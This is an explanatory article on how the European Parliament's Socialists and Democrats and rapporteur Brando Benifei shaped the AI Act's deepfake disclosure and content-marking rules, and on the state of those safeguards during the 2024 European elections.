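# The Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament on deepfakes, AI content labelling and elections

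## The Socialists and Democrats, Brando Benifei and the first draft rule on deepfakes, 2021 to May 2023

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the centre-left group in the European Parliament, the European Union's directly elected chamber. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the group, was one of the two lawmakers who steered the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, through Parliament. Among other things, the Act requires companies to mark the content their AI systems generate and people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose that the content is fake. These duties began as a single paragraph on deepfakes in the draft that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a generative AI system.

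Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) are elected on national lists and then sit in political groups with allies from other countries. Germany's Social Democratic Party and Italy's Democratic Party, to which Benifei belongs, both sit with the S&D. A group needs at least 23 MEPs from at least a quarter of the member states, and the groups share out committee posts, speaking time and the drafting of laws roughly according to size. The S&D was the second-largest group in both the 2019 and 2024 parliaments, behind the centre-right European People's Party. It held about a fifth of the seats, so it needed votes from other groups to pass anything.

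Parliament cannot pass a law alone. The Commission proposes a law, then Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, each settle a position and have to agree on one text. Their negotiators do most of this in closed meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. In Parliament, a committee names a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's position and later negotiates for it. Two committees handled the AI Act jointly, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, so Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, served as co-rapporteurs.

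A co-rapporteur writes the first draft and has a seat in the trilogues but no casting vote, and Benifei had to negotiate this file with many other members. The title page of the committees' 665-page report, published in May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023), lists rapporteurs from three further committees, for industry, culture and legal affairs. Members tabled more than 3,000 amendments. The Inquirer's *As AI booms, EU lawmakers wrangle over new rules* quotes Benifei complaining, "You have to talk to some 20 MEPs every time." A text with his name on it therefore shows what he could get a liberal colleague to sign or, later, what a majority across the groups would accept, and is weaker evidence of what the S&D would have written by itself.

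### Marks, watermarks and labels

A deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. One example is a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on social media in May 2023. Łabuz (2023) chose this case in *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* because the image depicts no people, and reports that it led to brief losses on the New York Stock Exchange.

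A visible label is a notice that a person can see or hear, such as the tags that Meta announced in February 2024 for AI-generated images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A machine-readable mark is a signal in a file, or attached to it, that lets software detect that AI made or altered the content. OpenAI, for instance, uses an industry standard called C2PA to attach a record of origin to images from its DALL-E 3 generator. A watermark is a machine-readable mark embedded in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID hides one in the pixels of a generated image.

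*Generative AI Transparency*, a 2024 brief by the Commission's in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, compares watermarks with metadata, which is data attached to a file. Metadata leaves the content untouched and is easy to read, but anyone can strip it out with ordinary tools, and raw text has nowhere to carry it. A watermark is part of the content and goes wherever the content goes, but it alters the content slightly, needs a special detector, and may fail after editing or a deliberate attack. The scientists concluded that no existing technique was good enough across text, audio, images and video. They added that with open-source models, removing either kind of mark can be as simple as deleting one line of code.

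### Draft Article 52

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained none of these provisions. It sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few uses and left most others alone. A listed set of "high-risk" uses had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment before reaching the market. Article 52, which later became Article 50, was somewhat separate from these risk categories and dealt only with disclosure. Companies that built chatbots had to make sure people knew they were talking to a machine, unless this was obvious. Anyone using a system to read emotions or to sort people by biometric data had to inform the people exposed to it.

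The third paragraph covered deepfakes and applied to "users", whom the final law calls deployers. If a user's system generated or manipulated an image, audio recording or video that resembled existing persons, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, the user had to disclose that the content was artificial. The Commission did not specify how prominent the disclosure should be or when it should appear. The paragraph did not cover text or the companies that built the generators, which had no duty to mark anything. The draft's definition of a user excluded personal, non-professional activity, so people who posted deepfakes in a private capacity did not have to disclose them.

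The duty had two exceptions. It did not apply where the law authorised the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. It also did not apply where the use was necessary for freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. The second exception is wide enough to cover satire and cinema easily, and a campaign team could try to claim it for an attack video. Łabuz warned that loose phrasing would invite deliberate abuse of the exceptions.

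The European Commission's draft required disclosure for deepfake systems rather than placing them on the high-risk list. In the *Explanatory Memorandum* that accompanied the draft, the Commission wrote that such systems posed "specific risks of manipulation" and that disclosure would let people "make informed choices or step back from a given situation". It gave no separate reason for keeping deepfakes off the list, and Łabuz could find no clear rationale either, but one can reconstruct the general logic. The Commission had modelled the list on product-safety law, under which a system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, such as scoring a person's credit, and a video generator has no single purpose. The Commission also wanted to confine heavy obligations to cases where it judged them strictly necessary. The last paragraph of Article 52 still allowed for a system that owed disclosure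 and also counted as high-risk.

Many analysts thought the choice too lenient. Matúš Mesarčík and colleagues, whose critique Łabuz summarises, wanted deepfakes on the high-risk list because they can directly violate fundamental rights, and doubted that a notice alone would leave citizens much better informed. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, asked for the same reclassification in September 2021, arguing that deepfakes can covertly steer public debate. Fernandez, a researcher at the University of Luxembourg, was surprised that the proposal covered deepfakes at all, given how hard they are to define, and questioned how anyone would enforce the new duty. *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a Rathenau Institute study commissioned by Parliament, was more favourable, describing the proposal as an opportunity to reduce some of the risks, provided that lawmakers regulated more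 than just the technology.

Critics also found it odd that the Commission had left deepfakes off the high-risk list but included the tools police use to detect them. Parliament's research service defended this, arguing that people need protection from state surveillance. Łabuz found the defence unconvincing because the classification put a heavier burden on the detection tools than on the deepfakes themselves.

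Still, Łabuz did not want every deepfake to count as high-risk. Some are harmless and some ruin lives, and there are too many to sort one by one. He preferred to keep the disclosure rule and treat narrow groups more strictly, with an outright ban on pornographic deepfakes. His more basic worry was that people who make deepfakes to deceive will not label them, whatever the law requires. That problem affects the critics' remedy as much as the Commission's rule, and Łabuz conceded that moving deepfakes to the higher category would probably not change the trend.

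### The co-rapporteurs' draft of April 2022

Benifei and Tudorache sided with the critics. In their draft report of 20 April 2022 (European Parliament, 2022), they proposed that two kinds of system should be subject to both disclosure rules and the high-risk requirements, "given their potential to deceive and cause both individual and societal harm". The first kind produces deepfakes of real people, which they reasoned can manipulate viewers and harm the people depicted. The second kind, which they called "AI authors", turns limited human input into news articles, opinion pieces, novels, scripts or scientific papers that would pass as human work.

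Most high-risk requirements fall on the company that builds a system, so the amendment would have reached the makers of deepfake tools, whom the Commission's third paragraph had left alone. Its scope was narrower than the criticism behind it, however. The new entry covered audio and video of existing persons. A still image of a burning building, like the Pentagon picture a year later, would have stayed under the disclosure rule. The co-rapporteurs also kept police detection tools on the high-risk list, oddity and all. And they were at pains to reassure industry that "high-risk" did not mean forbidden or undesirable; meeting the requirements, they wrote, would make a system more trustworthy and more likely to succeed on the European market. (The same draft added AI that parties and candidates use to influence votes, which has a history of its own.)

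Benifei and his liberal co-rapporteur explained that the draft held "the points on which the co-Rapporteurs could easily agree", so both accepted high-risk status for deepfakes in the spring of 2022. Benifei plainly supported it as Parliament's negotiator, but nothing in the draft identifies it as an S&D demand. Campaigners received the draft fairly warmly. AlgorithmWatch's *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations* praised it for "significant steps" on fundamental rights and singled out the heavier obligations on deployers.

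### ChatGPT and the committee vote of May 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days the member states settled their position in the Council. Under their version, a general-purpose system that could be built into a high-risk use would face the same rules as a high-risk system, according to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023). Critics called the definition fuzzy and feared the legal burden on open-source projects. A law that sorts systems by purpose is hard to apply to a system that can write a poem, a contract or a fake news story. In February 2023, Helberger and Diakopoulos argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023) that the risk-based approach was too limited for such tools.

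By March 2023, ChatGPT was sending EU rule-makers "back to the drawing board", according to *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023). To argue for reining in the technology, two German MEPs had read out speeches that ChatGPT had drafted. One appears to have been a Social Democrat, and so a member of the S&D.

The co-rapporteurs first responded in February 2023, when, according to The European Conservative, a partisan outlet, they called for high-risk status for AI that generates text without human oversight, to limit its use in disinformation campaigns; the objections came mostly from centre-right members. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, accused the EU of "hitting the panic button" in *ChatGPT amendment shows the EU is regulating by outrage* (2023). The dates do not support this charge, because Benifei and Tudorache had proposed a very similar entry in April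 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date without* noted that governments were also debating general-purpose systems before the release. ChatGPT made the question urgent and shifted attention from particular uses to the underlying models. In mid-March the co-rapporteurs proposed their own definition of general-purpose AI.

The two committees adopted the text on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. They had added rules for foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, providers of these models would have to assess and reduce risks, meet design, information and environmental requirements, and register in an EU database. Providers of generative models such as GPT would also have to disclose that AI had generated the content, design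 the model so that it did not produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used in training.

The first of these duties fell on the provider of the model, whereas the deepfake paragraph in the Commission's draft Article 52 bound only the user. Unlike that paragraph, it also covered text and applied whether or not the content resembled anything real. The summary did not specify what form the disclosure should take, and the requirement of a machine-readable mark came only with the final Article 50. Meanwhile, the high-risk entry for deepfakes and "AI authors" had been removed. Łabuz analysed Parliament's amendments as of June 2023 and found that deepfakes were still covered only by the transparency rules. It is unclear whether Benifei gave up the entry in exchange for the new duty on providers or lost it to the centre-right.

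Benifei said little about this in public. On the eve of the vote he told Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that "we can be proud of what we have done in just a few months". Afterwards, speaking as co-rapporteur, he talked about citizens' trust, fundamental rights and legal certainty for business, but did not mention deepfakes. There are very few statements on the subject from the group itself before June 2023. On its *AI Act* page, the S&D Group credits Benifei with leading the work and promises to protect citizens' rights and freedoms, but does not mention deepfakes or labels. The best evidence of an S&D politician's position in this period is therefore the draft that Benifei wrote with a liberal, though its main proposal on deepfakes had already been dropped.

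The committee text was not yet binding. The full Parliament had to endorse it at the session of 12 to 15 June before Benifei and Tudorache could open talks with the Council.

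## How the labelling duty was negotiated and what it requires, June 2023 to March 2024

On 13 June 2023, the day before the full Parliament voted, Benifei presented the committees' text to the chamber in Strasbourg as co-rapporteur. Speaking in Italian, he listed watermarking among its key points, as a way to identify the output of generative AI. He argued that draft Article 52 already provided for it "in effect", but that the trilogue would have to specify it more clearly. The remark takes up part of one sentence in the verbatim record of the session, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), and Benifei spent far longer on biometric surveillance.

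Nothing in Article 52 of Parliament's text, or in its new article on foundation models, required a machine-readable mark (European Parliament, 2024). Providers of generative models had to comply with the first paragraph of Article 52, the rule on chatbots. Parliament's press office had described this in May as a duty to disclose that AI had generated the content, but a rule about notices in a chat window is hard to read as requiring a mark on a picture that someone has downloaded and reposted. The third paragraph did require a visible label on deepfakes, but it placed that duty on the user. The closest it came to watermarking was an instruction to take account of technical standards and the state of the art when labelling.

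Like Benifei, Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, wanted more. He told the same session that Parliament, the Council and the Commission all saw the need for transparency in generative AI. He wanted a digital mark on images, videos and texts, and called this a central point. Tudorache spoke of "overwhelming consensus among all political groups" on the rules for foundation models. The published texts do not show who proposed which wording in the trilogues, but the idea of a digital mark seems to have been common ground before the talks began.

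Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and the first trilogue started that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

### What the group told the press

The S&D Group issued a press release at each stage of the law, but mentioned labelling only in the later ones. In *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, issued on the day of the June vote, the group listed what it had "managed to anchor in the text": a ban on real-time facial recognition in public, impact assessments, a role for trade unions, and bans on predictive policing and some emotion recognition. It also took credit for bringing systems like ChatGPT into the law. The release did not mention labels, watermarks or deepfakes, although Benifei had raised watermarking in the chamber the day before.

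Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. In *S&Ds lead the way to world’s first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the S&D Group again left labelling off its list of gains. Benifei, quoted as co-rapporteur, said generative AI can enhance creativity but can also spread fake news and deepfakes that "can harm people and endanger our democratic debates". He then turned to enforceability. He had begun with the rules for powerful foundation models, so he probably meant those rules, rather than a label, as the answer to the danger. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* release on the December deal also left out labelling, so the omission was not unique to the S&D.

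Parliament passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The S&D Group and Parliament's press office both described the labelling duty that day, and neither description quite matches the law. In the S&D Group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, Benifei said the group had "fought to ensure" that "all content generated by AI will be clearly indicated". He was speaking for the S&D and crediting it, which he had not done when he asked for watermarking as Parliament's negotiator. The press office described the duty more narrowly. According to its release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, only deepfake images, audio and video "need to be clearly labelled".

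### Article 50, paragraph by paragraph

Article 50 has seven paragraphs, and the wording of the duties has not changed since 2024. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page shows that a later amendment changed only the seventh paragraph, on codes of practice. The fullest official interpretation is the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published more than two years after the vote. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

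Paragraph 1 keeps the chatbot rule for providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market. What counts as obvious now depends on what a reasonably observant person would think.

Paragraph 2 requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to add a machine-readable mark so that software can detect the output as artificial. It does not use the word "watermark". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #8* (2024) lists metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as other possible methods. The chosen method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and the provider may take account of cost and the limits of each type of content. Because of that qualifier, a provider whose mark disappears after heavy rewriting has not necessarily broken the law. This could matter a good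 deal for text, which the Commission's own scientists had found hardest to mark.

The duty to mark does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or that do not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. The law firm William Fry explains in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that the guidelines exclude grammar correction and translation from the duty, but require marks on summaries and on paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure. The Commission also excludes source code and very short strings of characters.

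Paragraph 3 deals with emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, whose deployers must inform the people exposed.

Paragraph 4 requires deployers who use AI to make or alter a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. According to the European Commission, a person must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. If a deepfake belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, excluding content that might confuse its audience. An image that places a real politician in a plainly humorous scene qualifies. If a piece both informs and entertains, the ordinary disclosure rule applies.

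The same paragraph has a separate rule for text. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, includes politics, public health and consumer safety among such matters. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, provided that somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer has to examine the substance, not just the spelling. A newspaper therefore has to label an AI-written report on an election unless an editor has checked it properly.

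Each of the first four paragraphs also exempts uses that the law authorises for fighting crime, although people who report offences through a public chatbot must still be told that it is a machine. Paragraph 5 requires that people get the information clearly, and no later than when they first encounter the system or the content. Under paragraph 6, a system that counts as high-risk must also meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

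### The final text beside the drafts

The table compares the Commission's draft with Parliament's mandate and the law.

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Final Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable mark | None | None | Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text |
| Subject of a deepfake | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events | People who appear to say or do things they did not, without their consent | Existing persons, objects, places, entities or events |
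| Form of disclosure | Unspecified | Clearly visible label, with the maker's name where possible | Clear and distinguishable, by first exposure |
| Text | Not covered | Covered if it met the deepfake definition | Separate rule for unreviewed text on matters of public interest |
| Free expression and art | Exempt where necessary | Exempt where necessary; lighter disclosure for evidently creative works | Lighter disclosure for evidently creative works |

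Parliament's version limited deepfakes to depictions of people, so it would have left out the picture of the Pentagon explosion, which the Commission's draft covered. It was also inconsistent. Article 52 covered text, but Parliament's separate definition of a deepfake, reproduced in *New EU AI legislation* by the campaign group KEI, named only audio, images and video. The trilogue fixed both problems by returning to the Commission's broader list of subjects and giving text its own rule. It also dropped the condition about consent, the attempt to have makers named and the broad exception for free expression. A campaign team can now argue only that its video is evidently satire or art, and even then it has to make some disclosure.

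The biggest addition is the machine-readable mark, which Benifei had publicly requested. The March 2024 claim goes further than the law. It is nearly true if "clearly indicated" means that software can find a signal in the file, apart from exceptions such as editing. But most people would take it to mean that they will be able to tell when content is AI-generated, which is wrong. The Commission gives the example of a generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which is not a deepfake and needs no visible label. An AI-written novel doesn't need one either, nor does an AI-written newspaper report that an editor has checked. The press office's version understates the duty by omitting the rule on text and the provider's mark.

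### A foreign minister selling cryptocurrency

At a discussion of AI literacy in the European Parliament, Benifei gave the example of a video in which a foreign minister or prime minister encourages people to buy cryptocurrencies, according to Economic.bg's *The AI Act is the beginning*. (The outlet's publisher is a partner in the research project behind the event.) He suggested that, thanks to the Act, citizens who come across such a video will at least know that it is probably fake. Whether they will know depends on who made the video and which tools they used.

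If a trading firm makes the video with a commercial generator and runs it as an advertisement, the company that offers the generator must have built in the machine-readable mark before putting the product on the market. This duty applies whether or not the customer is honest, and even if the company is based outside the EU or releases the system as open source. Article 50 does not oblige developers who publish only a model or another component, rather than a complete AI system, to add marks, though the European Commission encourages them to.

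The trading firm is the deployer and must add the visible label. The video is a deepfake because the minister is a real person and the speech would look authentic. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a generated video of someone resembling a politician who addresses an audience. Intent is irrelevant to the definition, so the firm must label the video even if it never meant to deceive anyone. The duty also applies if the firm is based abroad but posts the video on the open internet. If the firm hired an advertising agency and left all decisions about AI to it, the agency is the deployer instead.

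The social network that carries the advertisement is neither provider nor deployer of the video generator. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not require them to. Any obligation has to come from elsewhere, chiefly the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including risks to elections.

If a private person makes the same video, for fun or out of dislike for the minister, and posts it, no label is required. The Commission expressly excludes individuals who spread deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity from the deployer's duty, however many people watch. The generator's hidden mark should still be in the file, and Freshfields regards it as essential for identifying "private" deepfakes. But viewers cannot see the mark, so it informs them only if they or the platform run a detector.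 In the University of Sydney's *Deep Fakes and the AI Act*, a summary of his own research, Łabuz expects platforms to close this gap by making individual users label their creations.

The private exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from such videos. They are acting professionally and must label the videos. The guidelines also extend a professional deployer's duty to anyone acting on its behalf, which would presumably include a volunteer who makes videos for a party's campaign.

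A habitual swindler therefore counts as a professional user and must label the content, but will not do so. National market surveillance authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they first have to find the swindler, who may have little or no turnover and has presumably already accepted the risk of prosecution for fraud.

### Deceivers, definitions and Benifei's reply

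Łabuz repeated his worry about deceivers once the text was final, writing in the University of Sydney summary that professional producers of disinformation "would not comply with any rules". He considers non-consensual pornography the Act's worst omission, and adds that disclosure would not prevent the harm even if the maker complied, because the victim suffers whether or not viewers know the video is fake. In *Deep fakes and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Łabuz (2024) credits the negotiators with progress but argues that the Act targets one group of deepfakes and leaves others unregulated or poorly regulated.

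He welcomes the legal definition for covering more than faces and for leaving out text, but complains that EU law describes deepfakes slightly differently in three acts, and in two ways within the AI Act alone. For instance, the Act's definition requires that content "resembles" something that exists, while the explanatory recital refers to an appreciable resemblance.

The word "existing" causes more trouble. In *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, Łabuz (2025) points out that on a narrow reading the label would not apply to synthetic media that show no identifiable person, place or event. A realistic video of an invented nurse describing chaos in an invented hospital could mislead voters as effectively as a deepfake of a real minister, yet nobody would have to label it. Łabuz proposed interpreting the definition by its purpose, so that such videos count. In 2026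 the European Commission adopted much the same solution, requiring only that the subject could plausibly exist. This interpretation fits the law's aim better than it fits the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a company facing a fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

The rules are also difficult to apply to ordinary photo editing. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) concluded that providers and deployers would struggle to comply because the provisions were unclear, and that the exceptions might be too broad or too limited. Under the guidelines, colour correction or removing a passer-by will usually not create a deepfake, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may. Much still depends on judging each image and its likely audience.

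Benifei gave the sceptics a modest answer at the literacy event, saying that people today can believe things that are false and "we can at least give them a transparency tool". This would have been a weak defence of the Commission's draft, which relied entirely on the person making the deepfake to disclose it. It is a better defence of the final text, under which the provider's mark goes into the file whatever the user intends. Marking works well for advertisers, broadcasters and campaign teams that have a reputation to protect, and fairly well for careless amateurs if platforms look for the marks. The cryptocurrency video is about the hardest case he could have picked, because a competent swindler will choose a tool that adds no mark or strip the mark out, and viewers used to labels might even trust the video more for not having one. Benifei told the same audience that the Act could promote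 AI literacy but not deliver it, and that delivering it would take further laws and money at both European and national level.

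## The attempt to have safeguards before the European elections of June 2024

Parliament settled its position on the AI Act in June 2023, less than a year before the European elections of 6 to 9 June 2024. Breton told the chamber in Strasbourg on 13 June 2023 that the AI Act would take effect only in 2026, according to the European Parliament's record. In the same speech he called disinformation a crucial question at the start of an important electoral cycle.

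### Benifei's call for early application

On 14 June, after the vote on the mandate, Benifei suggested a way to avoid the delay. Agence Europe quoted him as saying: "I think we should discuss early implementation for foundation models and generative AI." He called this "a personal opinion", so it was neither part of Parliament's mandate nor a position of the S&D. He also pointed to the Digital Services Act, which would start applying to the largest platforms that August.

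Singling out these rules made some sense because they were the most likely to affect synthetic campaign material and did not depend on the slower process for certifying high-risk systems. But they did require marking techniques that worked, and the Commission's own scientists still found those techniques inadequate in 2024.

Within a week, the personal opinion had become a negotiating point. At a digital summit in Brussels on 21 June, Benifei discussed the coming talks with the Council. According to Mangin's *'AI Act', Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation*, the trilogue of 18 July would be a chance to insist on applying parts of the law early, or applying it early to certain systems such as generative AI. Benifei thought the talks "could be a bit tricky" and wanted them finished before the start of 2024.

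Benifei got his deal in December 2023, but it did not include early application. *Innovation, transparency, and risk* (Baccini, 2024) sets out the timetable that Parliament approved in March 2024. The bans would apply six months after the law entered into force, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and most of the rest, including the labelling duties, after twenty-four. The rules for models therefore apply a year before the labelling duties, which looks a little like half of what Benifei had asked for, though nothing links the choice to him. It is unclear whether the governments refused early application or Parliament's negotiators dropped it.

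The idea would have failed in any case because the Act was published too late. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of democracy-support organisations. A regulation cannot bind anyone before publication, so even a clause applying the rules on generative AI immediately would have missed the vote by more than a month.

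### Promises in place of rules

The Commission's stopgap was the AI Pact, under which companies would volunteer to follow the Act before they had to. Breton promoted it in his June 2023 speech as a way to prepare businesses, and the Commission launched it that November. In the June debate, Benifei supported the Pact and a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI as useful efforts, provided that nobody meant them to replace the binding rules. He added that Parliament would not let large companies or governments use them to weaken the law. On 21 June he repeated that he would watch both initiatives so that they "do not have a problematic impact" on the legislators' work.

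His condition that promises must not replace the AI Act's binding duties kept those duties in the law. It could not protect the June 2024 elections, because none of the duties were in force yet.

Benifei returned to the gap in March 2024, less than three months before the elections. On the day of Parliament's final vote, he said that companies and institutions would need support "because the Regulation will not be mandatory right away". In *Benifei* (2024), an interview by Baccini, he proposed economic incentives for companies that complied early and said this "should start now". But he was answering a question about costs for business and did not connect the incentives with the elections. When asked about further legislation, he chose AI in the workplace.

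In February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and other technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. According to Euronews (2024), its first commitment was to identify realistic AI-generated images or certify where content came from.

### The Commission's election guidelines

The Digital Services Act (DSA) provided the nearest thing to early application, as Benifei had hinted it might. On 26 March 2024 the Commission published election guidelines for very large platforms and search engines. DW's *EU asks Facebook, TikTok to identify and label AI deepfakes* (2024) quotes Breton as saying the Commission was "making full use of all the tools offered by the DSA".

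The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) advise companies to align their policies with the AI Act before it applies. Platforms that offer generative tools should make the output detectable through watermarks, metadata or other methods, particularly when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties. Platforms that carry other people's content should label deepfakes clearly and keep the label in place when users share a post. They should also give users simple labelling tools and require advertisers to label AI content.

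The guidelines go further than Article 50 in some ways. They address social networks directly, which Article 50 does not. They also cover realistic images that "depict events as real that did not happen", even if the images resemble nothing that exists, so a platform following them would label a realistic image of a riot in a fictional town.

The largest platforms are legally required to assess and reduce risks to elections, but the specific measures in the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The Commission also qualified the measures on generative AI with "to the extent technically feasible". Smaller platforms could use the guidelines as inspiration.

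The Commission also asked platforms to prepare early for the regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, another law that came too late for the elections. The EU published it on 20 March 2024, but most of it did not apply until 10 October 2025. During the elections, only the definitions and a rule against refusing advertising services to a European party or parliamentary group solely because of where it was established applied, according to the European Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025).

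Under this regulation, a political advertisement must carry a notice stating that it is political, who paid for it and how it was targeted. Unlike a deepfake label, this notice is required whether or not the advertisement is truthful, so a fabricated advertisement can carry a correct one. Meta and Google responded to the regulation by deciding to stop running political advertisements in the EU, which its drafters presumably did not want, and Meta complained of "unworkable requirements", according to the news site Pulse Z.

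### The parties' code of conduct

On 9 April 2024, the European parties signed the *Code of Conduct for the 2024 European Parliament Elections* (2024), a set of fourteen commitments that the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA drew up with them and the Commission. They agreed to use AI-generated content only when it was "clearly labelled" and not to use deceptive fakes of candidates or officials. The code also encourages watermarks. Its labelling rule is stricter than Article 50 because it covers every AI image in a campaign, realistic or not, but the code is voluntary and provides for no penalties.

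The Party of European Socialists (PES), a federation of national parties whose MEPs sit in the S&D group, signed it, but the group itself did not. The PES campaigns across Europe and the group works inside Parliament, so the signature shows what the wider political family promised for the campaign, not the group's own position. National parties could sign separately, but few did. The list includes the Irish Labour Party and the Social Democrats of Sweden and Finland, but not Benifei's Democratic Party or the German Social Democrats.

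On the far right, Identity and Democracy was likewise both a group in Parliament and a European party, and only the party signed. Mangin (2024) reported in *Code of conduct for elections* that it did not sign with the others on the day but said it would adhere. The party's best-known members, the National Rally in France and Lega in Italy, did not add their own names.

### Systems built to influence voters

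Parliament had also tried to address elections by regulating the AI systems themselves. In April 2022, the co-rapporteurs proposed that the high-risk list include AI that parties and candidates use to influence votes. Parliament kept a version of this in its June 2023 mandate, and it survived the trilogues, unlike the entry for deepfakes.

The final entry covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software for organising a campaign. *Recital 62* of the law, on the European Commission's website, justifies the entry by citing the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote and of harm to democracy and the rule of law.

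Labelling informs the audience of a piece of content, while the high-risk rules require a product's developer to assess and reduce its risks before it goes on sale. If a party commissions a chatbot to persuade people to vote for its candidate, the chatbot is high-risk, and its developer must meet those requirements and also make sure voters know they are talking to a machine. If the party instead uses an ordinary image generator to make a poster of migrants crowding a beach, only the labelling rules can apply to the poster, because the generator was not designed to sway elections and so is not high-risk. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines from 2026 place tools for generating campaign material outside the high-risk entry.

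EPD had long objected that a test based on intention would cover almost nothing, but it found the draft guidelines broader than it had expected. They include targeting tools for political advertisements and applications that recommend a party to a voter. They might also include a general chatbot that lacks safeguards against giving voting advice, though EPD wants the Commission to state this more plainly. They exclude a platform's ordinary recommendation system, even though the Commission accepts that it can influence political opinions.

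None of this applied in June 2024. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and are now due to apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027.

### What researchers found in the campaign

The broadest study of the campaign is *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024), which Democracy Reporting International produced with the Kofi Annan Foundation. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón asked researchers in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden how common generative AI was in the campaign, who used it and why. They compared the answers with published investigations and interviewed experts. They collected known cases, and did not sample posts at random or measure how much synthetic content an ordinary voter saw.

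They found no significant and widespread use, and most of the examples were still images. Far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy were among the most consistent users. In Italy, the monitoring group Alliance4Europe counted 19 posts with AI images by Lega and its leader, Matteo Salvini. One used a pregnant man to represent Europe and a traditional family to represent Italy. In Germany, local branches of Alternative für Deutschland posted pictures of young people who do not exist, explaining why they supported the party.

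In France, AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) identified 51 instances on Facebook, Instagram and X. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón treat these as part of the European campaign, but AI Forensics also covered the French parliamentary elections that followed, so the number for the European elections alone may be lower.

The evidence on Identity and Democracy comes mainly from *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics unit. DFRLab found dozens of AI images dating back to autumn 2023, made with Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They showed migrants "invading" the EU, farmers' tractors at protests and unflattering versions of EU politicians. DFRLab found a label on only one. One video with nine such images reached 29,406 people on Facebook and Instagram.

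DFRLab concluded that nearly all these posts violated the parties' code. That is too sweeping, because a post from October 2023 could not have violated a code signed in April 2024. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón also overstate the case when they write that the far-right parties in the three countries had explicitly committed to labelling. Identity and Democracy had made that commitment, and the code asked it to encourage its members to comply, but the National Rally and Lega had not made it themselves. The basic finding still holds, because Identity and Democracy kept publishing unlabelled AI images after signing.

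None of the party campaigns in these accounts belongs to the socialist family, though DFRLab's investigation concentrated on the far right.

Deepfakes in the stricter sense were rarer. On TikTok, accounts used face-swapping to show three invented young relatives of Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal promoting the two politicians' parties. Some of the videos passed 600,000 views before they disappeared, and the anonymous creator called them a social experiment. In February, Russia's former president Dmitry Medvedev shared a crude, easily spotted fake of a France 24 report, in which a cloned voice described a Ukrainian plot to kill President Macron.

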